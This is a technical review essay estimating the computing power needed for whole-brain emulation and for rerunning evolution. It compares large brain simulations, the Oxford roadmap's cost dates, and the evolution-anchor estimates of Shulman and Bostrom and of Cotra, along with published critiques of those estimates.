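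The values must also travel between the memory and the processor. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an early paper from Fudan University on a human-scale simulation, describes chips with 16 gigabytes of memory that can transfer one terabyte per second. Reading the full memory once therefore takes 16 milliseconds. If a program had to read all of its memory for every 1-millisecond step, it would run at least 16 times slower than a real brain, however fast the processor was.

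Links between chips are slower still. A neuron may have thousands of targets spread over many chips, and a spike has to reach them all before the program can move on. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this traffic as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. The program it describes reduces the traffic by giving each neuron a stand-in on every chip that holds some of its targets. When the neuron fires, the program sends only a short index number to each of those chips, and the stand-in delivers the spike locally.

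For decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of memory has risen 1.6-fold and that of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 41 trillion FLOP/s in 2004 and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan is about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory.

Some laboratories build event-driven hardware instead. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but about 780 to match even the low estimate of 10^14 synapses.

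### The largest simulations so far

Several groups have run simulations large enough to compare with these estimates.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-like network, Blue Gene (2006) | 22 million | 11 billion | six compartments | 5,942 seconds |
| Human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65–119 seconds |
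| Visual areas of macaque cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | about 15 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | many compartments | about 32 seconds |

The Fudan simulation is the only one at human scale that runs no more than about a hundred times slower than real time. An earlier one, by Izhikevich in 2005, had more synapses (10^15), but it ran on 27 processors and took 50 days to simulate one second. It also saved memory by regenerating the connections as needed, which wouldn't work for copying a particular brain.

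*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the Fudan model, which ran on 14,012 GPUs. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second. About four times as many spikes less than doubled the running time, so a large part of the running time does not depend on the number of spikes.

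The model has about as many neurons as a human brain, but most of its wiring is invented. Lu and colleagues took MRI scans of a co-author and divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging some 3.6 million neurons each. A scan that detects the direction of nerve fibres gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks, and the team then drew the individual connections at random. The scan cannot show which way signals travel, and the team assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

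They also gave each neuron far fewer inputs than a real one has, an average of 1,000 in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum. Multiplying these averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the published total of 47.8 trillion, which may therefore count each connection twice. According to Golosio and colleagues, the program does not store individual synapses. If so, loading a real connectome would require a different design and much more memory.

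The synaptic strengths came from a smaller version with 200 million neurons. Software adjusted that version until it reproduced the blood-oxygen signals in the author's brain scans, and the full model then drew its strengths at random from the fitted distributions. At rest, the model's signals closely match the measured ones, with a correlation of 0.93, but the fitting used those same measurements. While the author judged pictures, the correlation was 0.98 in the visual area where the modellers had fitted the input, and averaged 0.53 across the brain. A match in a signal averaged over millions of neurons is very weak evidence that any one of them behaves correctly. The model also leaves out learning and the delays before spikes arrive.

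The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but models each in much more detail, including its branches and the flow of ions through them. Allen Institute researchers built it with a Japanese team, using the institute's recordings of individual cells and its atlas of connections between brain regions. They had no mouse connectome to copy, so they must have generated most individual connections from more general data. The speed in the table comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

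Golosio and colleagues project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, which is close to the size of the human cortex. Their largest actual run had about 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs.

### What these runs cost in practice

Multiplying a machine's peak speed by how much slower than real time it ran gives the capacity it would need to keep up with a brain. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, estimate that the Fudan run used about a tenth of an exascale machine, or 10^17 FLOP/s. At 65 times slower than real time, the model would need

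10^17 × 65 = 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

If the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of synapses, a human brain with 10^14 to 10^15 of them would need about 10^19 to 10^20. That is at least as high as the corrected figure for level 4. Wang and Aimone conclude that today's largest machines are in the right range to model every synapse, but this is true only if the model may run much slower than a brain.

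Very little of this capacity goes into arithmetic. At 5 FLOP per neuron per millisecond and 10 FLOP per arriving spike, one second of the Fudan model takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP. In the 65 seconds the machine took to simulate that second, it could have performed over a thousand times as many. The real program does more arithmetic per neuron than this estimate assumes, but even a tenfold increase would leave the processors over 99% idle, mostly waiting for data.

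The same calculation for the detailed models gives even larger gaps.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron, in real time |
|---|---|
| Five compartments, 2025 estimate | 4 million |
| Six compartments, Blue Gene (2006) | 3 billion |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 100 billion |
| Many compartments, Fugaku (2025) | 1.4 trillion |

The Fugaku figure assumes that the run used the whole machine. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) mentions a full-scale run but doesn't specify whether the reported speed comes from that run. The simulated neurons probably have far more than five compartments, which would explain part of the gap. The Blue Gene model, a fairer comparison, needed nearly 800 times the capacity of the 2025 estimate for a similar neuron.

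Better software could recover some of that, since programmers have put far less effort into making brain simulation efficient than into making AI training efficient. The 2025 estimates count only the operations in the equations, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, but a project also has to pay for the time the machine sits idle. With current software, the 2025 estimates probably understate the computing capacity a project would need to buy by two or three orders of magnitude.

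More realistic models will also need more computation. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. Because learning takes place over days or months, studying it in a reasonable time would require a model that runs much faster than a brain, which adds further to the computing power needed.

### The roadmap's dates against actual prices

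Sandberg and Bostrom also predicted when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level, using two trends. Computing speed per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 years in the trend based on supercomputers, and every 6.4 years in the one based on ordinary computers. For a $1 billion project, the dates come 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other.

| Level | $1 million, faster trend | $1 million, slower trend | $1 billion, slower trend |
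|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 | 2023 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2049 |
| 6, small molecules | 2044 | 2087 | 2068 |

The 2019 date was far too early. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer like El Capitan at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1/350 of the 10^18 that level 4 supposedly needs. Chips alone are cheaper. If a 10^15 FLOP/s chip costs $30,000, $1 million buys 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is still only about 1/30 of the requirement. That figure also counts low-precision operations and leaves no money for the rest of the machine.

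The faster trend had a poor starting point. It implied that $1 million already bought 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. The roadmap supports this by citing Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s that year but cost far more than $1 million.

The slower trend has predicted prices well so far. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2023, and El Capitan passed that speed in 2024 for roughly $600 million. If the trend continues, $1 million will buy as much between the mid-2030s and about 2040, slightly earlier than predicted. The Fudan run suggests that a real-time emulation using current software would need 10 to 100 times more capacity, which adds another 6 to 13 years.

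Memory has fallen further behind. The roadmap forecast that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8 petabytes needed for level 4. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so 8 petabytes would take about one and a half such machines, costing about $900 million. Slower memory is much cheaper, but using it would worsen the delays described above.

### A forecast that combines the uncertainties

The roadmap's dates cover only the computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to forecast when human emulation itself would arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random from a chosen range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In each one, the model draws:

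- a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology and typically varying by about one level
- a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future course for computer prices, from a curve fitted to past data that eventually levels off
- a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning begins
- the time needed to develop scanning, about 10 years on average
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, which varies much more.

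Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements (computing, scanning and neuroscience) is in place. The median date is 2064, with half of the successful scenarios falling between 2053 and 2080. Computing is the last to be ready in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become good enough.

The choice of price curve has a large effect on these results, even when the assumptions about brains stay the same. An older set of price data moves the median to 2059 but raises the share of scenarios that never succeed to 51%. A plain exponential curve, which never levels off, moves the median to 2115 because it misses the rapid improvement after 2000.

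Sandberg acknowledges that other results come directly from his guesses. Scanning is rarely the last technology to arrive in his model because he assumes it will take about ten years and have no budget limit. The microscope and proofreading costs estimated earlier make both assumptions look optimistic. He also leaves out memory because he expects there to be enough of it many years before there is enough processing power.

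Which requirement comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If it is computing, researchers will be able to emulate small animals first, and people will see human emulation coming for years. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come when computers are already much faster than necessary. A project could then run a great many copies at once, or a few at far above human speed. Where Sandberg's results cluster most densely, $1 million buys fewer than 1,000 emulations when emulation first succeeds, but in a quarter of the scenarios where computing is not the last to arrive, it buys billions.

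## Counting the computation done by evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a computer that repeated enough of the process should be able to produce it again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
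3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution on a human timescale.

If all three premises are true, programmers will soon be able to evolve a human-level intelligence. The second could be false even though humans exist, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where intelligent life evolved. The third is about computing power, and testing it requires an estimate of how much computation evolution did.

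That estimate also matters to people who don't intend to rerun evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, points out that if evolution can produce something, there is an upper limit on how hard it is to produce. Engineers can plan, use theory and search deliberately, so they should need less effort than blind mutation did, though how much less depends on the problem.

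### Why the counts cover only nervous systems

Most of evolution had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. Simulating each prokaryote with just one FLOP/s would take about 5 × 10^30 FLOP/s, which is 500 times what it would take to simulate all animal neurons in real time, using Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count and a very simple model of each neuron. Simulating a cell's chemistry would take far more than one FLOP/s, and single-celled life is several times older than nervous systems.

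An engineer can skip nearly all of this. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply a cell with energy. If the discoveries useful for intelligence are in the structure of nervous systems, at most the last billion years of evolution are relevant.

Shulman and Bostrom then count neurons instead of animals. A program that evolves creatures has to test each one to decide which should reproduce, and this test, called the fitness function, usually takes more computation than any other part of the program. A test of intelligence would probably have to let the creature's brain develop, learn and act, so the computation it needs depends on how many neurons the computer must simulate. By this measure, testing one human takes as much computation as testing 280 million roundworms.

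Shulman and Bostrom mention the computer scientist Eric Baum's view that some earlier developments were relevant too, because the way genomes are organised helps evolution find good designs. If programmers had to evolve that organisation from scratch, a count of neurons would leave out part of the computation.

### An estimate based on insects

Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons alive at any one time goes as follows:

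- insects: 10^19
- neurons per insect: 10^5, as in a fruit fly
- insect neurons: 10^19 × 10^5 = 10^24
- all animals, allowing ten times as many: 10^25

They deliberately chose high numbers, and note that most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the total because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

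Shulman and Bostrom allow the computer one year to simulate a billion years of evolution. It must therefore run a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to running 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons in real time.

The last factor is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron, which varies enormously with the level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom take their figures from the 2008 Oxford roadmap. The table multiplies each figure by 10^34 to get the required speed, then by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year to get the total computation.

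| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41 – 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed multi-compartment neurons | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 4 × 10^50 – 4 × 10^51 |

The one-year deadline affects only the speed, not the total.

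### The printed range is wrong at the lower end

Shulman and Bostrom give the required speed as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is too low. Even their largest reduction, three orders of magnitude below the simple neuron model, still gives 10^34 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one arithmetic operation about every 17 minutes.

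They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice, going from 10^37 to 10^34 and then to 10^31. This is only a guess, since they print the inputs and the result but not the steps.

Another claim in the same passage fits the corrected figure better. Shulman and Bostrom write that a century of continued Moore's law would not be enough to close the gap between existing computers and the required speed. They start from Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and assume that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years. After a century, a computer would reach about 8 × 10^30 FLOP/s, almost exactly the printed lower end. If the lower end is 10^34, that computer would still be about a thousand times too slow, and closing the gap would take another 20 years.

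Bostrom printed the same range, with the same inputs, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody seems to have published a correction. The error makes little difference for most purposes, because even 10^31 FLOP/s is 15 orders of magnitude above the K computer's 10^16, but it matters for comparisons with other estimates. Over a year, the printed range starts at a total of 3 × 10^38 FLOP and the corrected one at 3 × 10^41.

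### An estimate based on worms

The other widely used count is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra, who like Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train an AI system that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points was the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons:

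- time since the first neurons: about 600 million years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds
- creatures alive at any one time: 10^21
- computation per creature: 10^4 FLOP/s
- total: 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

The typical creature in this calculation is a nematode, a small worm from the group that includes *C. elegans*. Cotra says *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s allows a little more than one operation per synapse per second.

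Cotra chose worms after comparing them with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each, Carlsmith's central figure, perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second. All nematodes together perform 10^25, only slightly more. But there were far fewer humans for nearly all of history, while tiny animals have probably always been abundant. She concluded that the average animal over the whole period must have been close to a worm.

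She calls these creatures our ancestors, but the numbers cover all the nematodes alive at a given time, most of which have no human descendants. Counting them all is right if the aim is to measure the whole evolutionary search, including its failures.

### Why the two estimates differ

With very simple model neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's total is 10^41, about 3.5 orders of magnitude smaller. Cotra doesn't count neurons, but a *C. elegans* has 302, so her estimate can also be expressed in terms of neurons.

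| Factor | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 1.5 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Time in seconds | 3.2 × 10^16 | 10^16 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | 3,200 | 3.5 |

The times differ partly because a billion years is 1.7 times as long as 600 million years, and partly because rounding 600 million years down from 1.9 × 10^16 seconds to 10^16 removes nearly another factor of two.

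The estimates of computation per neuron differ because they measure different things. Shulman and Bostrom's 1,000 FLOP/s is enough to update a very simple neuron once per millisecond, with one operation per update. Cotra's 33 FLOP/s would allow one operation every 30 milliseconds, too little to run even the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Her figure is closer in kind to Carlsmith's, which is an estimate of the computation needed to match a brain's performance.

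A worm neuron is also much simpler than most, with about 25 synapses, compared with several hundred for a fruit fly neuron and thousands for a human one. Shulman and Bostrom ignore this difference by assuming the same amount of computation for every neuron. Cotra avoids the problem for worms by starting from synapses, but only by leaving out animals with more synapses.

The corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is just three times Cotra's total. The totals are close because two large differences in assumptions cancel. Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons as Cotra, but only 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which is 33 times lower than her figure and a thousand times lower than their own figure for very simple neurons. Their least demanding model represents whole groups of neurons, while Cotra's figure is based on individual synapses.

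### How many animals there are

Cotra took her population figure from Brian Tomasik's *How many wild animals are there?*, which gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes. Tomasik calls the numbers in his summary table "amateur estimates". Cotra used the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's figure of 10^21 nematodes is probably right to within a factor of two. In 2019 van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes. About a tenth of soil nematodes live deeper, which brings the total on land to 4.9 × 10^20. The number in the seabed is less certain. A common rough figure is 10^21, but *How many neurons are there?* (2018) derived 9 × 10^19 from a review of 128 studies of seabed life. Adding the land and seabed estimates gives a total between 0.6 and 1.5 × 10^21.

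Shulman and Bostrom cite a 1952 source for their figure of 10^19 insects. *How many neurons are there?* traced the same round number to counts of small soil animals, mostly mites and springtails. Mites are relatives of spiders, and zoologists no longer classify springtails as insects. A 2023 estimate by Rosenberg and colleagues also puts the number of soil arthropods (the group that includes insects, mites and springtails) at 10^19, about 95% of them mites and springtails.

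The total of 10^19 has held up well, but the typical animal is much smaller than a fruit fly. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, so *How many neurons are there?* uses an estimate of 5,800, scaled down from a fruit fly's neuron count by body size.

The table combines these populations with published neuron counts, using a fruit fly for the larger land arthropods.

| Group | Animals alive | Neurons per animal | Total neurons |
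|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 0.6–1.5 × 10^21 | 302 | 1.8–4.5 × 10^23 |
| Mites and springtails | about 10^19 | 5,800 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Larger land arthropods | 5 × 10^17 | 140,000 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Copepods and other small marine animals | 8 × 10^18 to 10^20 | up to about 700 | up to 7 × 10^22 |
| Fish | up to 3 × 10^16 | up to 5 million in the commonest small fish | 0.4–1.5 × 10^23 |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 86 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

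The total is between 3 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 is therefore 10 to 30 times too high, mostly because they assumed that every mite and springtail has as many neurons as a fly, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals. Cotra's estimate, based on worms, implies 3 × 10^23 neurons, which is at the bottom of the range.

The fish row is one of the weakest because researchers have counted the neurons of very few fish species, so the estimate applies the density of neurons in a zebrafish brain to all the others. *How many neurons are there?* gives a total of 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 in its summary but 1 to 3 × 10^24 in its main text. Even so, the total seems to be known to about one order of magnitude, even though it depends on counts of worms in ocean-floor mud.

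Insects would account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate if it included them. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) therefore isn't quite right that Cotra could treat every animal except nematodes as a rounding error. A fruit fly has over 50 million synapses, so at Cotra's rate per synapse it would perform about 7 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The 5 × 10^17 larger land arthropods would then perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, about three times as much as all the nematodes. Including them would raise Cotra's total from 10^41 to about 4 × 10^41 FLOP, which is a small change by the standards of these estimates.

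### From animals alive today to all of history

*How many neurons are there?* gives two estimates in neuron-years (one neuron alive for one year). Both assume that the number of neurons stayed about the same throughout the period they cover. This is hard to check because there are no neuron counts from 500 million years ago.

The lower estimate, 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years, assumes that neurons reached roughly their present number when insects appeared, about 470 million years ago, and leaves out everything earlier. The higher estimate, 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years, starts 540 million years ago and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals, as reconstructed by a model of the Earth's past.

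In neuron-years, Cotra's estimate is about 10^32, at the bottom of this range. Shulman and Bostrom's is 10^34, 15 to 90 times higher than the results of the two attempts.

The neuron-years can then replace both the population and the time in the original calculations. At Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 1.1 to 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years come to about 1 to 7 × 10^41 FLOP. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, they come to 3 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 FLOP. The choice between these two rates changes the result by a factor of 30, compared with a factor of about six from the uncertainty in the number of animals and the length of history.

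Across the range of neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom consider, the computation needed to simulate one neuron varies by ten orders of magnitude. If any of those models could be the right one, even a perfect census of every animal that ever lived would barely narrow the estimate. The estimate depends mainly on how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce for intelligence to evolve, which can't be learned by counting animals.

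### The count as a soft upper bound

Cotra used the figure of 10^41 FLOP for rerunning evolution to estimate how much computation might be enough to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. She did not expect anyone to carry out such a rerun. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the figure a "soft upper bound" and explain that if the algorithms people design are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should need no more computation than evolution did.

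Cotra's evidence for this includes AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, as much as evolution performed in a hundredth of a second at 10^25 FLOP per second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Cotra also expects engineers to need smaller populations than evolution did and to have clearer tests of ability.

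Her evolution estimate is a soft upper bound because she thought there was about a 10% chance that training would take even more computation, and considered 25% defensible too. She gave another 10% to the evolution estimate. The remaining 80% went to five possibilities requiring less computation, based on the size of the human brain, the information in the genome or the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Those based on brain-sized neural networks had central estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

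The 10% for evolution covers a wide range. Cotra centred it on 10^41 FLOP, with a typical spread of five orders of magnitude and more of the probability on the lower side. She believed that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, so she had reason to move the centre down as well. She left it where it was for several reasons:

- She might have underestimated evolution's computation, by leaving out the precursors of neurons or the cost of simulating the DNA of very small animals.
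- Some AI researchers would argue that even more computation is necessary.
- Moving it down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below her most expensive estimate based on neural networks, although the evolution estimate is supposed to represent less efficient methods.

She also writes that she spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others. The figure of 10^41 therefore looks somewhat more precise than it is. It is the middle of a very wide range, and correcting the number of worms by half an order of magnitude would be a small change compared with the uncertainty.

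In the forecast, the evolution estimate mainly adds probability to late dates, so giving it more weight makes the predicted arrival of transformative AI later, as Ahuja and Schmidt note. They also report a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, who proposed cutting its weight to 3% because he considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if training it needed more computation than evolution had used.

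Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which no longer looked plausible by 2026. Alexander attributes the error mainly to growth in effective computing, which combines the amount of computing used to train AI with improvements in algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He finds that the choice of biological estimates mattered much less. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and using only the one he considers most plausible, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. (Alexander gives the evolution estimate as 10^45 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the number in Cotra's report.)

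The largest training runs of 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude less than 10^41. If effective computing grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 32 years to grow that much. At 10.7-fold, it would take 17 or 18. Neither rate is likely to last that long, since part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year. But at the faster rate, growth would cover the 3.5 orders of magnitude between Cotra's estimate and Shulman and Bostrom's in only about three and a half years.

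Some later forecasters have stopped using biological estimates. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* forecast, replaced the biological estimates in Cotra's framework with his own estimate of the computation required and kept the rest.

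## What the evolution estimates leave out

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation inside nervous systems, as do the larger totals that follow from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals. One run might not be enough, because evolution on Earth may have been extremely lucky. However, programmers aiming for intelligence could skip much of what evolution did, because evolution was not directed at producing it.

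Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the criticisms of Cotra's figure, point out that critics rarely distinguish the computation evolution performed from the computation people would need to get the same result on a computer. A correction may apply to only one of these. For instance, the computation needed to simulate an environment counts only toward the second, because evolution took place in the real world.

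### The cost of a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, accepts Cotra's count of neurons but objects that nobody can calculate how a neuron behaves without also calculating what the animal senses. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to track the board as well as run the player. He mentions two possible worlds: the computer game *Minecraft*, which needs a machine of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere. He doesn't estimate the missing computation, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

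Ahuja and Schmidt turned his examples into totals by running each machine for the whole of Cotra's 10^16 seconds. *Minecraft* comes to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere they used Japan's Earth Simulator, which comes to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or four trillionths of Cotra's total. They acknowledge that this is too high, because the machine simulates a day of weather in 25 minutes. That takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, almost the same as *Minecraft*.

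These computing requirements are so small because the simulated worlds are so coarse. The *Minecraft* machine draws the scene for one player, and a global weather model divides the air into cells kilometres wide. Neither simulation is detailed enough to determine what a worm is touching.

At the other extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose argues that a true upper bound has to include every molecule, since DNA is what evolution changes. The calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, is:

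- people: 10^10
- atoms per person: 10^28
- allowance for other life and the environment: 10^6
- computation per atom: 1 FLOP/s
- time: 10^16 seconds
- total: 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt object that nothing supports the factor of a million and that one FLOP/s per atom is almost certainly much too low. The 2008 Oxford roadmap allows 10^18 FLOP/s per molecule, which would raise the total to roughly 10^78.

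The table adds two intermediate cases, using Cotra's 10^21 worms and the Earth's surface area of 5 × 10^14 square metres.

| Simulated world | FLOP per simulated second | Total FLOP | Compared with Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One *Minecraft* world, or a coarse atmosphere | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | negligible |
| A *Minecraft* machine for every 25 square metres of Earth | 10^25 | 10^41 | equal |
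| A *Minecraft* machine for every worm | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times larger |
| Every atom, at 1 FLOP/s | 10^44 | 10^60 | 19 orders of magnitude larger |
| Every molecule, at the roadmap's rate | 10^62 | 10^78 | 37 orders of magnitude larger |

Which row applies depends on how little detail the simulated world can have and still favour intelligence. The world has to give the animals' senses something to respond to, and it has to affect which animals reproduce. Any other detail wastes computation. For example, the simulation can include a rock that animals trip over without modelling its molecules. But if the world is too simple, a fixed routine is enough to survive, and a larger brain is a net disadvantage. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation and favours very skilled play, but the skill is limited to Go. Much of the difficulty in a real animal's life comes from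 other animals, whose brains the existing counts already include.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest simulated world in which a brain could evolve, then gave up. One idea was to simulate only what the human ancestor with the sharpest senses could perceive, but microbes influenced human evolution without being perceived. Simulating a smaller planet would take less computation, but the planet would have fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations. They also realized that any answer would be a guess about what might be enough, and would no longer be based on what evolution actually did.

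Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly, instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Evaluating a creature with a well-designed test might also take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime. They considered using robots in the real world, which would need no simulated environment, but robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

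Cotra also expected simulating brains to take more computation than simulating their surroundings. She noted that in video games, running the AI player took roughly as much computation as running the game. If that held for evolution, including the environment would only double the total. However, those AI players were far larger than a worm's brain, which she estimated at 10^4 FLOP/s. With two million worms per square metre, doubling the total would add only 10^4 FLOP/s per worm to simulate its body and surroundings. Her argument works better for a rerun of evolution with fewer creatures and larger brains, which engineers would probably prefer.

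According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin, another critic of Cotra's estimate, thinks simulating the environment could take a significant share of the total computation, but she doesn't see it as a technical obstacle, given the state of virtual reality. Nobody has yet evolved anything close to human intelligence in a simulated world, so no such world has been shown to be rich enough. The molecular totals are very unlikely to be relevant, but a few extra orders of magnitude would be hard to rule out.

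### Sunlight as a limit

Evolution's computation can also be bounded without counting neurons. Life runs mostly on sunlight, and Landauer's principle gives the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take. Ege Erdil combined the two, in a calculation that Ahuja and Schmidt describe:

- energy the Earth receives: 4 × 10^24 joules a year
- minimum energy per erased bit, at 3 degrees above absolute zero: 3 × 10^-23 joules
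- maximum number of erasures: about 10^47 a year

He then reduced this for four reasons:

- one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude)
- real systems use far more than the minimum energy (4 to 5)
- most sunlight does nothing for evolution (2 to 3)
- the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3 (2)

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. His full range gives 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over the same period.

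Only part of this reduction comes from a physical limit. The supply of sunlight and the temperature are well known, and they allow about 10^54 erasures in a billion years, or 10^52 FLOP at 100 erasures per FLOP. The rest comes from estimates of how much energy life wastes.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing the theoretical minimum with human efficiency. Most sunlight only warms air, rock and water, so the average joule reaching the Earth should produce less computation than a joule used by a person. Converting all the sunlight at the human rate should therefore give an upper bound. They get 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy the brain uses and 2 × 10^40 based on the food the whole body needs. Both results are slightly below Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that people who accept this method lower her estimate to about 2 × 10^40.

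The inputs they name give a much higher result. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight supplies 4 × 10^33 joules, and

5 × 10^13 × 4 × 10^33 = 2 × 10^47 FLOP,

over three million times their figure. Their review doesn't print the intermediate steps that would explain the difference. If evolution used between a hundredth and a thousandth of the sunlight, as Erdil assumed, the result falls to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which agrees with his. The agreement is not independent evidence, because his allowance for inefficient systems is about as large as the gap between a brain and the theoretical minimum.

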